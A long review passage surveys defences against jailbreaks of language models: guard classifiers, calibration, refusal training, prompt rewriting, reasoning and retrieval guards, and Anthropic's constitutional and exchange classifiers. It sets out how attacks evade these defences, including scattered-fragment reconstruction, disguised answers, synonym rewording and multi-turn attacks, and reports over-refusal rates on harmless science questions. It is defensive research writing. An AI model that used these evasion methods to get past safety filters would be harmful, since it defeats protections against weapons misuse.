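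Young also rewrote the instructions given to five of the guards in seven formats. Accuracy varied by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B but by only 1 point for Qwen3Guard-8B, the steadiest of the five. Qwen3Guard-8B also had the largest drop on new prompts, even though Young suggests that this stability could indicate good generalisation.

### One model, several boundaries

"Unsafe" covers many unrelated kinds of harm. An agent that deletes someone's email without permission has done something seriously wrong, but a filter for hate speech or weapons may detect nothing in the record of its actions. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that when one model has to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe for every kind of harm, these boundaries can interfere with one another.

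To test guards across many kinds of harm, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets. About half the samples are unsafe, and 35% of those belong to more than one of the 15 unsafe categories. Three language models labelled every sample, and the researchers accepted the label when all three agreed. Human annotators settled the other 12,327. More than 60% of the labels therefore came from the models alone, although Mo and colleagues describe the benchmark as human-annotated. Any error that all three models shared would have gone uncorrected.

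RouteGuard, a proposed guard system, uses a router to identify which areas of risk a conversation may involve: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct or social risks. A small specialist guard for each identified area then checks the conversation and lists any violations, and the system combines the lists. If the router identifies no risk area or the specialists find no violations, the system treats the conversation as safe.

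The evidence for interference is mixed. Among the smallest models, the agent-safety specialist scored 94.4% in its own area, compared with 80.6% for a general guard of the same size. The gain from specializing was about 5 points for physical harm and 3 for cybersecurity. The general guard did slightly better on non-violent misconduct, and among the largest models it also did better on social risks. A specialist seems most useful when an area's rules differ greatly from those of other areas, as they do for agents.

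Mo and colleagues also kept two of the nine sources out of training and used them as a test of unfamiliar material. They measured results with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

On samples from familiar sources, the largest RouteGuard had an F1 of 91.5% for detecting unsafe content. On unfamiliar sources it scored 66.3%, close to the 66.1% scored by a single LlamaGuard model trained on the same data. RouteGuard was better at naming the type of violation, with 53.0% against 46.4%. Knowing the type can help decide who should review a case or which rule applies, but RouteGuard does not stop many more harmful requests than the single model.

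The drop in F1 overstates how much worse RouteGuard became, since its accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.1%. Judging from the scores, unsafe samples were much rarer in the unfamiliar sources, which lowers F1 even when a guard's error rates stay the same. But this rarity cannot explain the F1 differences between guards. The retrained Qwen3Guard-8B and LlamaGuard scored 91.3% and 90.5% on familiar sources, but on unfamiliar ones Qwen3Guard-8B fell to 36.9%, nearly 30 points below LlamaGuard.

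RouteGuard's design makes it easier to add a new kind of risk. Developers can train another specialist without changing the existing ones, then update the router with examples sampled from all areas. In contrast, single guards trained on one new area after another got worse at naming types of violation. A laboratory could in principle add a chemistry specialist this way, but the router would still have to flag unfamiliar chemistry requests, because requests it classifies as safe never reach a specialist. GuardZoo does not test this. None of its 15 categories is devoted to hazardous biology or chemistry, and Mo and colleagues note that their unfamiliar sources do not cover new languages or newly emerging threats.

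### Whether a guard's confidence can be trusted

These failures would be easier to manage if the guard's score showed when it was likely to be wrong. A system could then send doubtful cases to a slower check or a person. This requires good calibration, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A harmfulness score of 0.03 corresponds to 97% confidence that a request is safe.

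Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting verdicts into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its actual accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − confidence|.

If a guard gave every verdict with 95% confidence but was right only 80% of the time, its ECE would be 0.15, or 15%.

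*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks. Even WildGuard, the best of them at judging prompts, had an average calibration error of 14.4%, and the researchers regard anything above 10% as poor. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration was worse on jailbreaks. On one set of jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so its labels were mostly right but its confidence was a poor guide to which ones were wrong. Calibration was generally better when guards judged the model's answers, perhaps because jailbreaks change the prompt more than the answer.

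Developers can adjust a guard's scores after training. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled examples, which makes all the guard's verdicts more or less confident. Liu and colleagues found that this helped when judging answers, but that a different correction worked better for prompts. Like moving a threshold, temperature scaling doesn't change how the guard ranks inputs, and the chosen constant may not suit inputs unlike the labelled examples.

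Changing the training may help more. Lek and colleagues built a guard called LLaDA-Guard that works in the opposite direction from most. Instead of predicting a label from the text, it estimates how well each label would explain the text:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

A positive score means that the label "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe" does. Because every word contributes to the estimate, a single alarming phrase should have less influence. On benchmarks excluded from its training, Lek and colleagues report an average calibration error of 8.75% for their model, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Their model also flagged 12% of the harmless but alarming prompts, about half of WildGuard's rate. Its overall F1 was 84.9%, almost identical to WildGuard's 84.8%. The main improvement was that the model's confidence better matched its accuracy. The tests used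 ordinary chat and safety benchmarks, not molecular notation or instrument files.

An average calibration error can also hide the mistakes that matter most. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied detectors for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in a document or other material it will process. On one test set of 838 documents, a detector had a low calibration error of 0.062 overall, but 0.907 on the 60 documents that contained attacks. The overall error was low because most of the documents were harmless and the detector scored those accurately. Attacks are probably even rarer in normal scientific traffic, so an average could hide such errors even more completely.

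Biswas also found that when detectors missed an attack, they rated it safe with at least 99% confidence on average. This follows partly from the test's design, because the detectors' thresholds were all below 0.03 and any attack they missed had to score below its detector's threshold. The detector with the error of 0.907 still caught 78% of the attacks because its threshold was only 0.004. A badly calibrated score can still support a useful yes-or-no decision if developers set the threshold on suitable examples, but it is much less useful for deciding which allowed requests deserve a second look.

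Some newer methods offer a statistical guarantee instead of relying on the raw score. They set the threshold using a sample of conversations, and the guarantee holds as long as later conversations come from the same mix. *Conf-Guard* (2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks spread over several turns. When thresholds set using only 10 of its 13 attack strategies were tested on unseen strategies, the method remained fairly reliable, but the guarantee failed with some underlying classifiers.

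## Refusal training, input rewriting and guards that reason

Statistical guarantees and tuned thresholds still depend on the underlying guard model. Developers can also train the main model to refuse, alter the prompt before it reaches the model, or have the guard write an analysis before giving a verdict.

### Teaching the model to refuse

Refusal training starts with sample requests and judgements about good and bad answers, and it changes the main model itself. In the most familiar version, people compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model (a second network that scores answers) learns to predict which one they prefer:

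P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. If a refusal scores 2 points more than a harmful answer, the predicted chance that people prefer the refusal is about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Because human comparisons are slow to collect, some developers write down principles instead and have a model criticise, revise and compare answers according to them. With either method, the model may not refuse a harmful request that looks unlike those in its training.

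Models that reason before answering can also learn to apply a safety policy. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, trains the model on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant rules, then rewards answers that comply with them. When the model receives a request, it recalls the policy and works out how it applies. This should help with unfamiliar wording, but the model can still misjudge a request's purpose, especially when the user lies about it.

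A third method, circuit breaking, targets the model's activations. Developers collect harmful and harmless text, then train the model so that its activations on the harmful text move far from the original ones, which disrupts the answer, while its activations on the harmless text stay almost the same. The method acts on the harmful content itself, so the model doesn't have to recognise a particular attack. However, developers need examples that separate harmful from harmless content, and these are hard to write for dual-use science.

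All three methods can produce a model that either answers fully or declines. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that this choice is too crude for subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI instead trained models to be as helpful as possible within a safety policy, judging the answer and not just the request. This improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

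Most refusals in one widely used safety dataset open with a stock phrase and then give a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models wrongly refused fewer harmless requests when trained on examples that kept the reason but dropped the stock phrase.

### Whether refusal carries over

Tests in technical fields have found large gaps in refusal training. On *SoSBench*, whose prompts name regulated hazards in specialist terms, DeepSeek-R1 broke safety policies in 84.9% of its answers and GPT-4.1 in 50.3%. Models did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer, but only up to a point, and open models specialised for a scientific field did markedly worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that Alibaba's open models Qwen-2.5-7B and QwQ-32B refused only 31.1% and 33.7% of the chemistry prompts in *SoSBench*.

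These models date from 2024 and 2025. The failure rates are probably inflated because the researchers who built the benchmark tried candidate prompts on three small models and looked for ones that drew a harmful answer from at least one. Qwen-2.5-7B was one of the three, so its poor score is partly a result of this selection.

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) used more recent models and a cleaner comparison. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five scientific agents. These agents add instructions, databases and chemistry software but leave the model unchanged. The researchers tried each direct request three times and counted one harmful answer as a successful attack. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which a program reworded each request in response to the model's earlier answers.

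| Model | Largest rise on direct requests | Adaptive attack on the model alone | Adaptive attack on the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70 points | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 points | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 18 points | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | none | 2% | 8–30% |

On its own, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of direct, undisguised requests, but inside an agent called DrugAgent the rate was 72%. Another agent, STELLA, did not increase the rate on direct requests for any of the models. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, kept refusing direct requests in all five agents, but the adaptive attack worked more often in each agent than on the model alone.

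A low attack success rate for a model tested alone is weak evidence that a laboratory assistant built on it will resist attacks. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the instructions, the tools or the repeated calls to the model weakened refusal in the agents. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones would work. The researchers ran the adaptive attack only once per combination, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

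Refusal can also fail to carry over from text to physical action. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that some models that refused a harmful task in conversation carried it out when they controlled a robot. The study used small samples and only one wording for each task, so it supports the existence of this gap more strongly than any estimate of how common it is.

### Altering the prompt

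Some jailbreaks depend on an exact sequence of characters, often one that a computer found by trial and error. Small changes to the prompt can break such an attack while leaving an ordinary question readable. One defence has a second model paraphrase the prompt. Another, retokenisation, splits the same characters into different tokens, the chunks in which language models read text. A third changes characters at random.

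SmoothLLM, an influential defence from 2023, combined random changes with a vote:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. The protected model answers every copy.
3. A simple check for refusal phrases labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance.
4. The majority label wins, and the user receives one of the answers that carry it.

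Voting helps only if the changes usually break the attack. If an attack has a 20% chance of surviving in each of five altered copies, it has about a 6% chance of surviving in at least three. If the attack is an ordinary-looking paragraph with an 80% chance of surviving in each copy, that figure rises to 94%, and voting is a worse defence than using a single altered copy.

In a 2025 comparison of jailbreak guardrails, Wang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with 10% of characters changed. It cut the success rate of computer-generated suffixes from 13% to 2%. But the average success rate across nine attacks was 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 23.7% with no guardrail. The increase comes from one multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Without that attack, SmoothLLM's average would be about 23.0%, slightly below the unguarded model's 23.8%. SmoothLLM also had one of the higher false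 positive rates.

Random character changes are especially damaging in science. In the SMILES notation for molecules, CCO is ethanol. Changing the last letter to C gives CCC, which is propane, and changing it to an opening bracket gives a string that describes no molecule. Aspirin can be written in 24 characters as CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, the whole string stays intact in only about 8% of copies. Protein sequences are just as fragile. Changing one letter in part of the haemoglobin sequence produces the form that causes sickle-cell disease.

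A misspelt English word is usually easy to recover from the rest of the sentence, but altering the string for a molecule can produce a sensible question about something else. A chemist who asked about aspirin could therefore receive a fluent answer about a different compound. The vote can't detect this because it checks only whether the model refused. Paraphrasing carries a similar risk if the second model "corrects" a string or an abbreviation. Retokenising keeps every character but splits the string into chunks the model may rarely have seen. A developer could leave chemical strings unaltered, but attackers could then try to hide requests inside text that looks like a chemical string.

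### Guards that write out an analysis

A reasoning guard leaves the prompt intact and uses more computation to judge it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ARBITER first writes the strongest harmless interpretation of the prompt, then separately the strongest harmful one. It compares the two, picks one, and outputs a label and, if the prompt is unsafe, the phrases that made it so. Each interpretation is limited to 24 tokens and the comparison to 40.

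Even so, the analysis is far longer than the label, so ordinary training, which averages the error over every token, would mostly teach the model to write analyses. Islam and colleagues instead average the error within each part of the output and then add the parts with different weights:

total error = label + evidence phrases + 0.5 × winner + 0.2 × alignment + 0.1 × analysis + 0.1 × formatting.

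The alignment term rewards a comparison that matches the correct interpretation. Part-by-part averaging was essential. With ordinary training, adding the two-sided analysis lowered the F1 score in eight of nine combinations of training set and test set. ARBITER, trained with part-by-part averaging, beat an ordinarily trained guard that gave no analysis in eight of nine. On unfamiliar datasets, the change ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 6. The comparison doesn't include a guard trained with part-by-part averaging but no analysis, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

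The version of ARBITER trained on the WildGuardMix dataset caught 96.15% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a separate jailbreak dataset, and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts there. AprielGuard caught about the same share of attacks but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts. Islam and colleagues count WildJailbreak as unfamiliar material, but several researchers worked on both datasets, so it may resemble the training data more than that classification implies.

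ARBITER's false positive rate varied widely between datasets, which its detection rate on WildJailbreak does not show. The same version flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts with alarming words in XSTest, a test for excessive caution, but 38.5% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 13.5% of that dataset's harmless prompts. Part of the difference may be that the datasets use different definitions of "unsafe". A laboratory's definition would be different again, and none of these datasets tests guards on specialist science.

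ARBITER's written analysis also does not always support its verdict. Two people examined 200 analyses and found that the comparison disagreed with the final label in about 15% of them. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard that did not reason.

### A guard that looks things up

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that can learn about new attacks without retraining. The guard relies on three collections: about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods, and about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced.

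An input agent compares each incoming prompt with the most similar stored prompts. If none is close enough, the agent checks whether the prompt follows one of the methods in the summaries. A prompt that passes goes to the protected model, and an output agent compares the model's answer with the stored answers. If the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system can add that prompt to its collection. The system also searches the web periodically for new prompts and papers.

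GuardrailAgent stopped 93.1% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B at the input and 93.9% overall. Meta's Llama Guard 4, the best of the other guards in the test, stopped 72%. But many of the attacks were familiar, because the stored papers describe several of the methods that Chang and colleagues used in the test, and some of the stored prompts come from the same methods. Detection was lowest, between 70% and 91%, for two methods that keep rewording a prompt until it works. The researchers also chose three old, weak models to protect so that the guardrail would have to stop most of the attacks.

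The output agent added little. The input agent missed 13.7% of the attacks that drew unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, and the output agent caught about a sixth of those it missed.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the system can adapt. Chang and colleagues started the input agent with no stored knowledge and let it learn only from attacks that the output agent caught. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. This learning worked quickly for attacks that reuse a template, but much less well for the two that keep changing their wording.

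Chang and colleagues also tried to evade the guard by replacing words with synonyms until a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of 1,440 reworded prompts, 232 got past the comparison with stored prompts, but only 48 also got past the check against known methods, and 20 produced a successful jailbreak. The attack was designed to evade only the comparison with stored prompts, so an attacker who targeted both checks might do better.

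GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless everyday prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In one case, it matched a request for a one-day tour of Rome with a stored "jailbreak" that was also a request for a travel itinerary. The system had gathered its examples automatically from public collections, and some were evidently harmless. Similar mistakes could affect scientists if a collection contained ordinary technical questions labelled as attacks, but the test included no specialist material.

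The input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check another 3.6, mostly spent waiting for an outside model to reply. A request cost about $0.006 if the input agent blocked it and $0.009 if it went through both checks. Those amounts are small for a researcher who asks a few questions a day, but both the cost and the delay would add up in an automated process that makes thousands of calls.

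### Which attacks each defence stops

Wang and colleagues tested guardrails one at a time, so their comparison doesn't measure combinations directly, but it shows where one defence is strong and another weak. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, for five of their nine attacks, and the average over all nine.

| Defence | Altered templates | Computer-generated suffixes | Bengali prompts | Scripted multi-turn | Adaptive multi-turn | Average of nine |
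|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals only | 49.0% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 22.7% | 91.0% | 23.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 50.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 89.3% | 85.0% | 30.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 91.0% | 16.3% |
| GradientCuff | 36.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 64.0% | 14.8% |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 14.3% | 92.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner on answers | 5.0% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 95.0% | 14.1% |

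Refusal training and Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier, each stopped attacks that the other missed. Prompt Guard stopped all of the altered templates, almost half of which worked against the model alone. It let through every Bengali prompt, but the model's refusal training still prevented harm in more than 95% of those cases.

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before a verdict, had the lowest average. It did better on altered templates when given the prompt alone, and slightly better on Bengali and scripted multi-turn attacks when also given the answer. This is consistent with how the attacks work, since a template leaves traces in the prompt, while a multi-turn attack may become obvious only in the answers. Checking answers also tends to cause fewer false positives. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless but alarming prompts when given only the prompt, and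 less than 5% when given the answer too. However, the check can't begin until the model has finished writing, so the user has to wait.

Reasoning added little security on average. WildGuard, which gives its verdict without an analysis, had an average attack success rate of 14.3% when reading prompts, less than one percentage point higher than GuardReasoner's. GuardReasoner was among the slowest guards and used the most memory.

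None of the defences handled the adaptive multi-turn attack well. GradientCuff did best, at 64%. It measures how small changes in the input affect the model's tendency to refuse, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. Adding it to a guard that reads text might therefore help more than adding a second text guard, though Wang and colleagues did not test that combination. Any extra layer can also add false positives, since a harmless request has to pass every check.

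## Training classifiers from written rules

A guard trained on public collections of prompts inherits their gaps, which often include specialist science. A developer can instead write down what a classifier should block and allow, then have a language model generate training examples from those rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and calls the written rules a constitution.

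The main concern was universal jailbreaks, because a novice attempting a long technical process needs correct help at nearly every step and usually can't tell whether an answer is right.

### From rules to a working filter

The published example of a constitution covers chemical weapons. It lists restricted content, such as help with obtaining or producing chemicals that an international treaty controls. A much longer list describes permitted content, including school laboratory work, battery chemistry and water purification. The permitted list also includes crimes such as phishing, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Some permitted entries share wording with restricted ones, such as "scaling up production" in farming, which should make it harder for the classifier to rely on suspicious words alone. Training data from the permitted list improved the classifiers'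 robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless requests better can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of them.

Next, Anthropic has a model write requests for the entries on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic trained this model to answer without refusing, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Programs then paraphrase the examples, translate them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks without changing their meaning or label, so the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless requests and answers, which it collects from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

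More training data did not always help. For an early prototype, Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks, but left them out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples among them were so close to the restricted content that they blurred the line between the two.

Two classifiers, both adapted language models, learn from the examples. The input classifier judges the request and also learns to block attempts to set up a code or cipher with the model, whatever the coded messages are about. A scientist who defines a private notation for a dataset could plausibly trigger this rule.

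The output classifier has to work while the user is already reading the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability p that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the system stops an answer it does not resume it, so what counts is the highest estimate so far:

running score after t tokens = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ).

If the first three estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the running score is 0.1, then 0.7, then 0.7 again, and a threshold of 0.6 stops the answer at the second token. Training on the running score alone can be unstable because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the individual estimates and gradually switch over:

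training score = (1 − ω) × pₜ + ω × max(p₁, …, pₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In a test with 10,000 attacks, the output classifier stopped an answer too late, after harmful material had already appeared, in 117 cases.

Finally, the researchers try many pairs of input and output thresholds and keep the pair that catches the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false positives. One limit is that the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, can rise by at most half a percentage point.

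### What attackers found

Anthropic first tested the prototype by inviting 405 people to try to break it through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. About 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer every question in a set of ten forbidden ones. Anthropic told them how the defence was built and, for most of the programme, let them revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if an automated grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in an unguarded model's answer.

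The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, probably about 4,700. None of their 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, and only nine had more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of an unguarded model's, no report had more than five that passed. One report at first seemed to succeed completely because a software fault kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

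In the most successful reports, participants mainly exploited the grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected phrases. The published success rates may therefore overstate how much useful help the attackers got.

Partial answers are less useful when a harmful process has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a novice has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a partial one. Based on their best attacker, they assume that with safeguards 60% of answers are full and 40% partial, which gives an average chance of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% per step. The chance of finishing 50 steps is then 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million, compared with 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without safeguards. These figures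 depend heavily on the novice getting only one try at each step, and someone who noticed a failure and asked again would do much better.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could run a general assistant with that refusal rate, so the prototype's success against attackers is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would resist attacks.

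The overhead figures usually quoted for Constitutional Classifiers come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. This version needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, describes this increase as not statistically significant. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

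Chemists would see a higher rate of false positives than that average. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so small classifiers' limited ability to interpret chemistry seems to be part of the problem.

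In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Conditions favoured the attackers, because they learned at once from a grader whether an answer had passed, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, attackers had found no universal jailbreak against the prototype in a similar number of hours. Much of the prototype's strength may have come from its tendency to refuse almost anything.

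### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing showed that classifiers that judge input and output separately can miss a harmful exchange when each half looks harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad kinds of attack that exploit this weakness. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through innocent material and has the model put them together, so the input classifier receives only fragments. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by replacing sensitive terms with ordinary words, and the output classifier receives the answer without the input that explains it.

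In January 2026, Anthropic published its remedy, an exchange classifier that judges an answer together with the request that produced it. The classifier first checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of text in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting the pieces together, and substitute words are easier to interpret alongside the message that introduced them.

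Cunningham and colleagues applied an existing input classifier, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, to the full exchange. It was larger than the old output classifier, so the checks took about 50% more computing. But the system refused 0.038% of real traffic in its first week of use, compared with 0.073% for the system with separate classifiers. Anthropic later reduced this overhead sharply by screening in stages, and its *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing for the staged system.

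An exchange classifier still judges one conversation at a time, so it cannot replace account monitoring.

Disguising a request also makes the model's answers less accurate, because the model has to decode the request and encode its answer while working on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that combined scattering with disguised answers, and to 49% under another. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. A novice who used it would get many wrong answers and have no easy way to spot them.

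The second attack reduced the model's ability much less, which suggests that attackers could find others that preserve still more of it. Opus 4 is also an old model, and stronger models may handle the extra work better.

### Comparing the two designs

To compare defences that faced different amounts of testing, Cunningham and colleagues use a rate:

high-risk vulnerability discovery rate = high-risk vulnerabilities found ÷ red-teaming queries submitted.

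A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight target questions, using the same half-detail standard as the earlier tests.

Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, or 0.0187 per thousand. They found 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or 0.0088 per thousand. The second rate is less than half the first, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities.

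Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 finds would have a 24.5% chance of being against it, and the expected number would be 3.7. The chance of two or fewer is the sum of the chances of none, one and two:

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249.

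If the true rates were equal, so few finds against the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The calculation also treats the finds as independent, but a person who discovers one method may use it to develop others, which makes small counts even less reliable.

The two tests differed in other ways too. The system with separate classifiers received three times as many queries, and a longer campaign gives attackers more time to build on what they learn. That system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected the more capable Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in models matters little because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But a more capable model might be better at following requests that are disguised in complicated ways, which would make the exchange classifier's task harder.

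Attack times also provide some support for the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older system got passing answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Two later systems that use exchange classifiers also had low discovery rates. The new design is probably better, but these tests show only roughly how much.

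### What rewriting the rules can and cannot do

When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the rules, generate new examples, retrain the classifier and reset its thresholds, without first collecting and labeling thousands of real examples. The same process can correct false positives. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced them by finding harmless subjects that a classifier tended to block and adding those subjects to the permitted list. Careful rewriting still takes time. Anthropic spent several weeks on its 2026 revision of Fable 5's biology rules, with advice from internal and external experts.

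The rules influence the classifier only through the training examples. If the model that writes the examples has little knowledge of a subject, the examples may be poor even when the rule is clear. A classifier's earlier training can also interfere. Sharma and colleagues got better results by starting from a model without safety training, probably because safety training had given the other models a different, broader definition of harm.

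A list can include only the dangers its writers thought of. The chemical weapons rules, for example, refer to a treaty's lists of controlled substances, so a newly discovered hazardous compound may fall outside the rules until someone adds it to those lists.

The rules also describe what content is harmful, but the classifier learns to recognize disguised versions of it mainly from the variations that developers include in training. That learning carries over to some new attacks. Sharma and colleagues built 5,681 test attacks with techniques they had kept out of the training variations, and they report that the guarded system refused more than 95% of such attempts. But the later reconstruction and obfuscation attacks succeeded because of how the system divided up the conversation, and better rules alone would not have fixed that.

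### Retraining after a new attack

Some researchers accept that new jailbreaks will get through and focus on blocking each one quickly once it is found. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful jailbreak from each of six attack methods, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones per method, and retrained Llama Guard 2 on these and harmless prompts. Retraining cut the success rate of new attacks using the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using altered versions the guard had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

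Adding the generated examples reduced the average success rate across both groups to about 1.3%, compared with 12% when only the original jailbreaks were repeated. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. However, the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so the experiment didn't test attackers who study the updated guard and adjust to it.

Attacks also change gradually. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector trained on early examples became less accurate as successful jailbreaks evolved. Regular retraining on the detector's own labels let it keep up, because the changes were slow enough for most of those labels to remain correct. If the detector missed every instance of a sudden new attack, this method would presumably train it to classify that attack as harmless.

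A more recent system has handled sudden changes in commercial use. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese technology company Sangfor updates a small guard model with 1.7 billion parameters:

1. Security staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours of their time.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless.
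3. Automated checks remove faulty examples. The system then keeps those that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones.
4. Sangfor retrains the guard on the new examples and those from earlier rounds, and releases it if it handles the new threat well without getting much worse at the old ones.

The harmless examples keep the guard from treating a style or subject as a sign of harm. For a new style of disguise, the system rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in that style. For a new harmful subject, it writes harmless requests about the same subject. Sangfor's original guard caught 43% of harmful requests about gambling. It caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. After the relevant updates, it caught about 98% or more of the harmful requests in each case and flagged less than 2% of the harmless ones.

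An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models generating the examples also handled poorly. The system covers only single requests and single exchanges. The update times exclude the time an attack went unnoticed before staff confirmed it.

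Each update did little to help the guard detect the next threat. After five rounds, its F1 score on requests disguised in mathematical symbols had risen only from 58% to 69%. The score reached 97% in the sixth round, when Sangfor trained the guard on that disguise.

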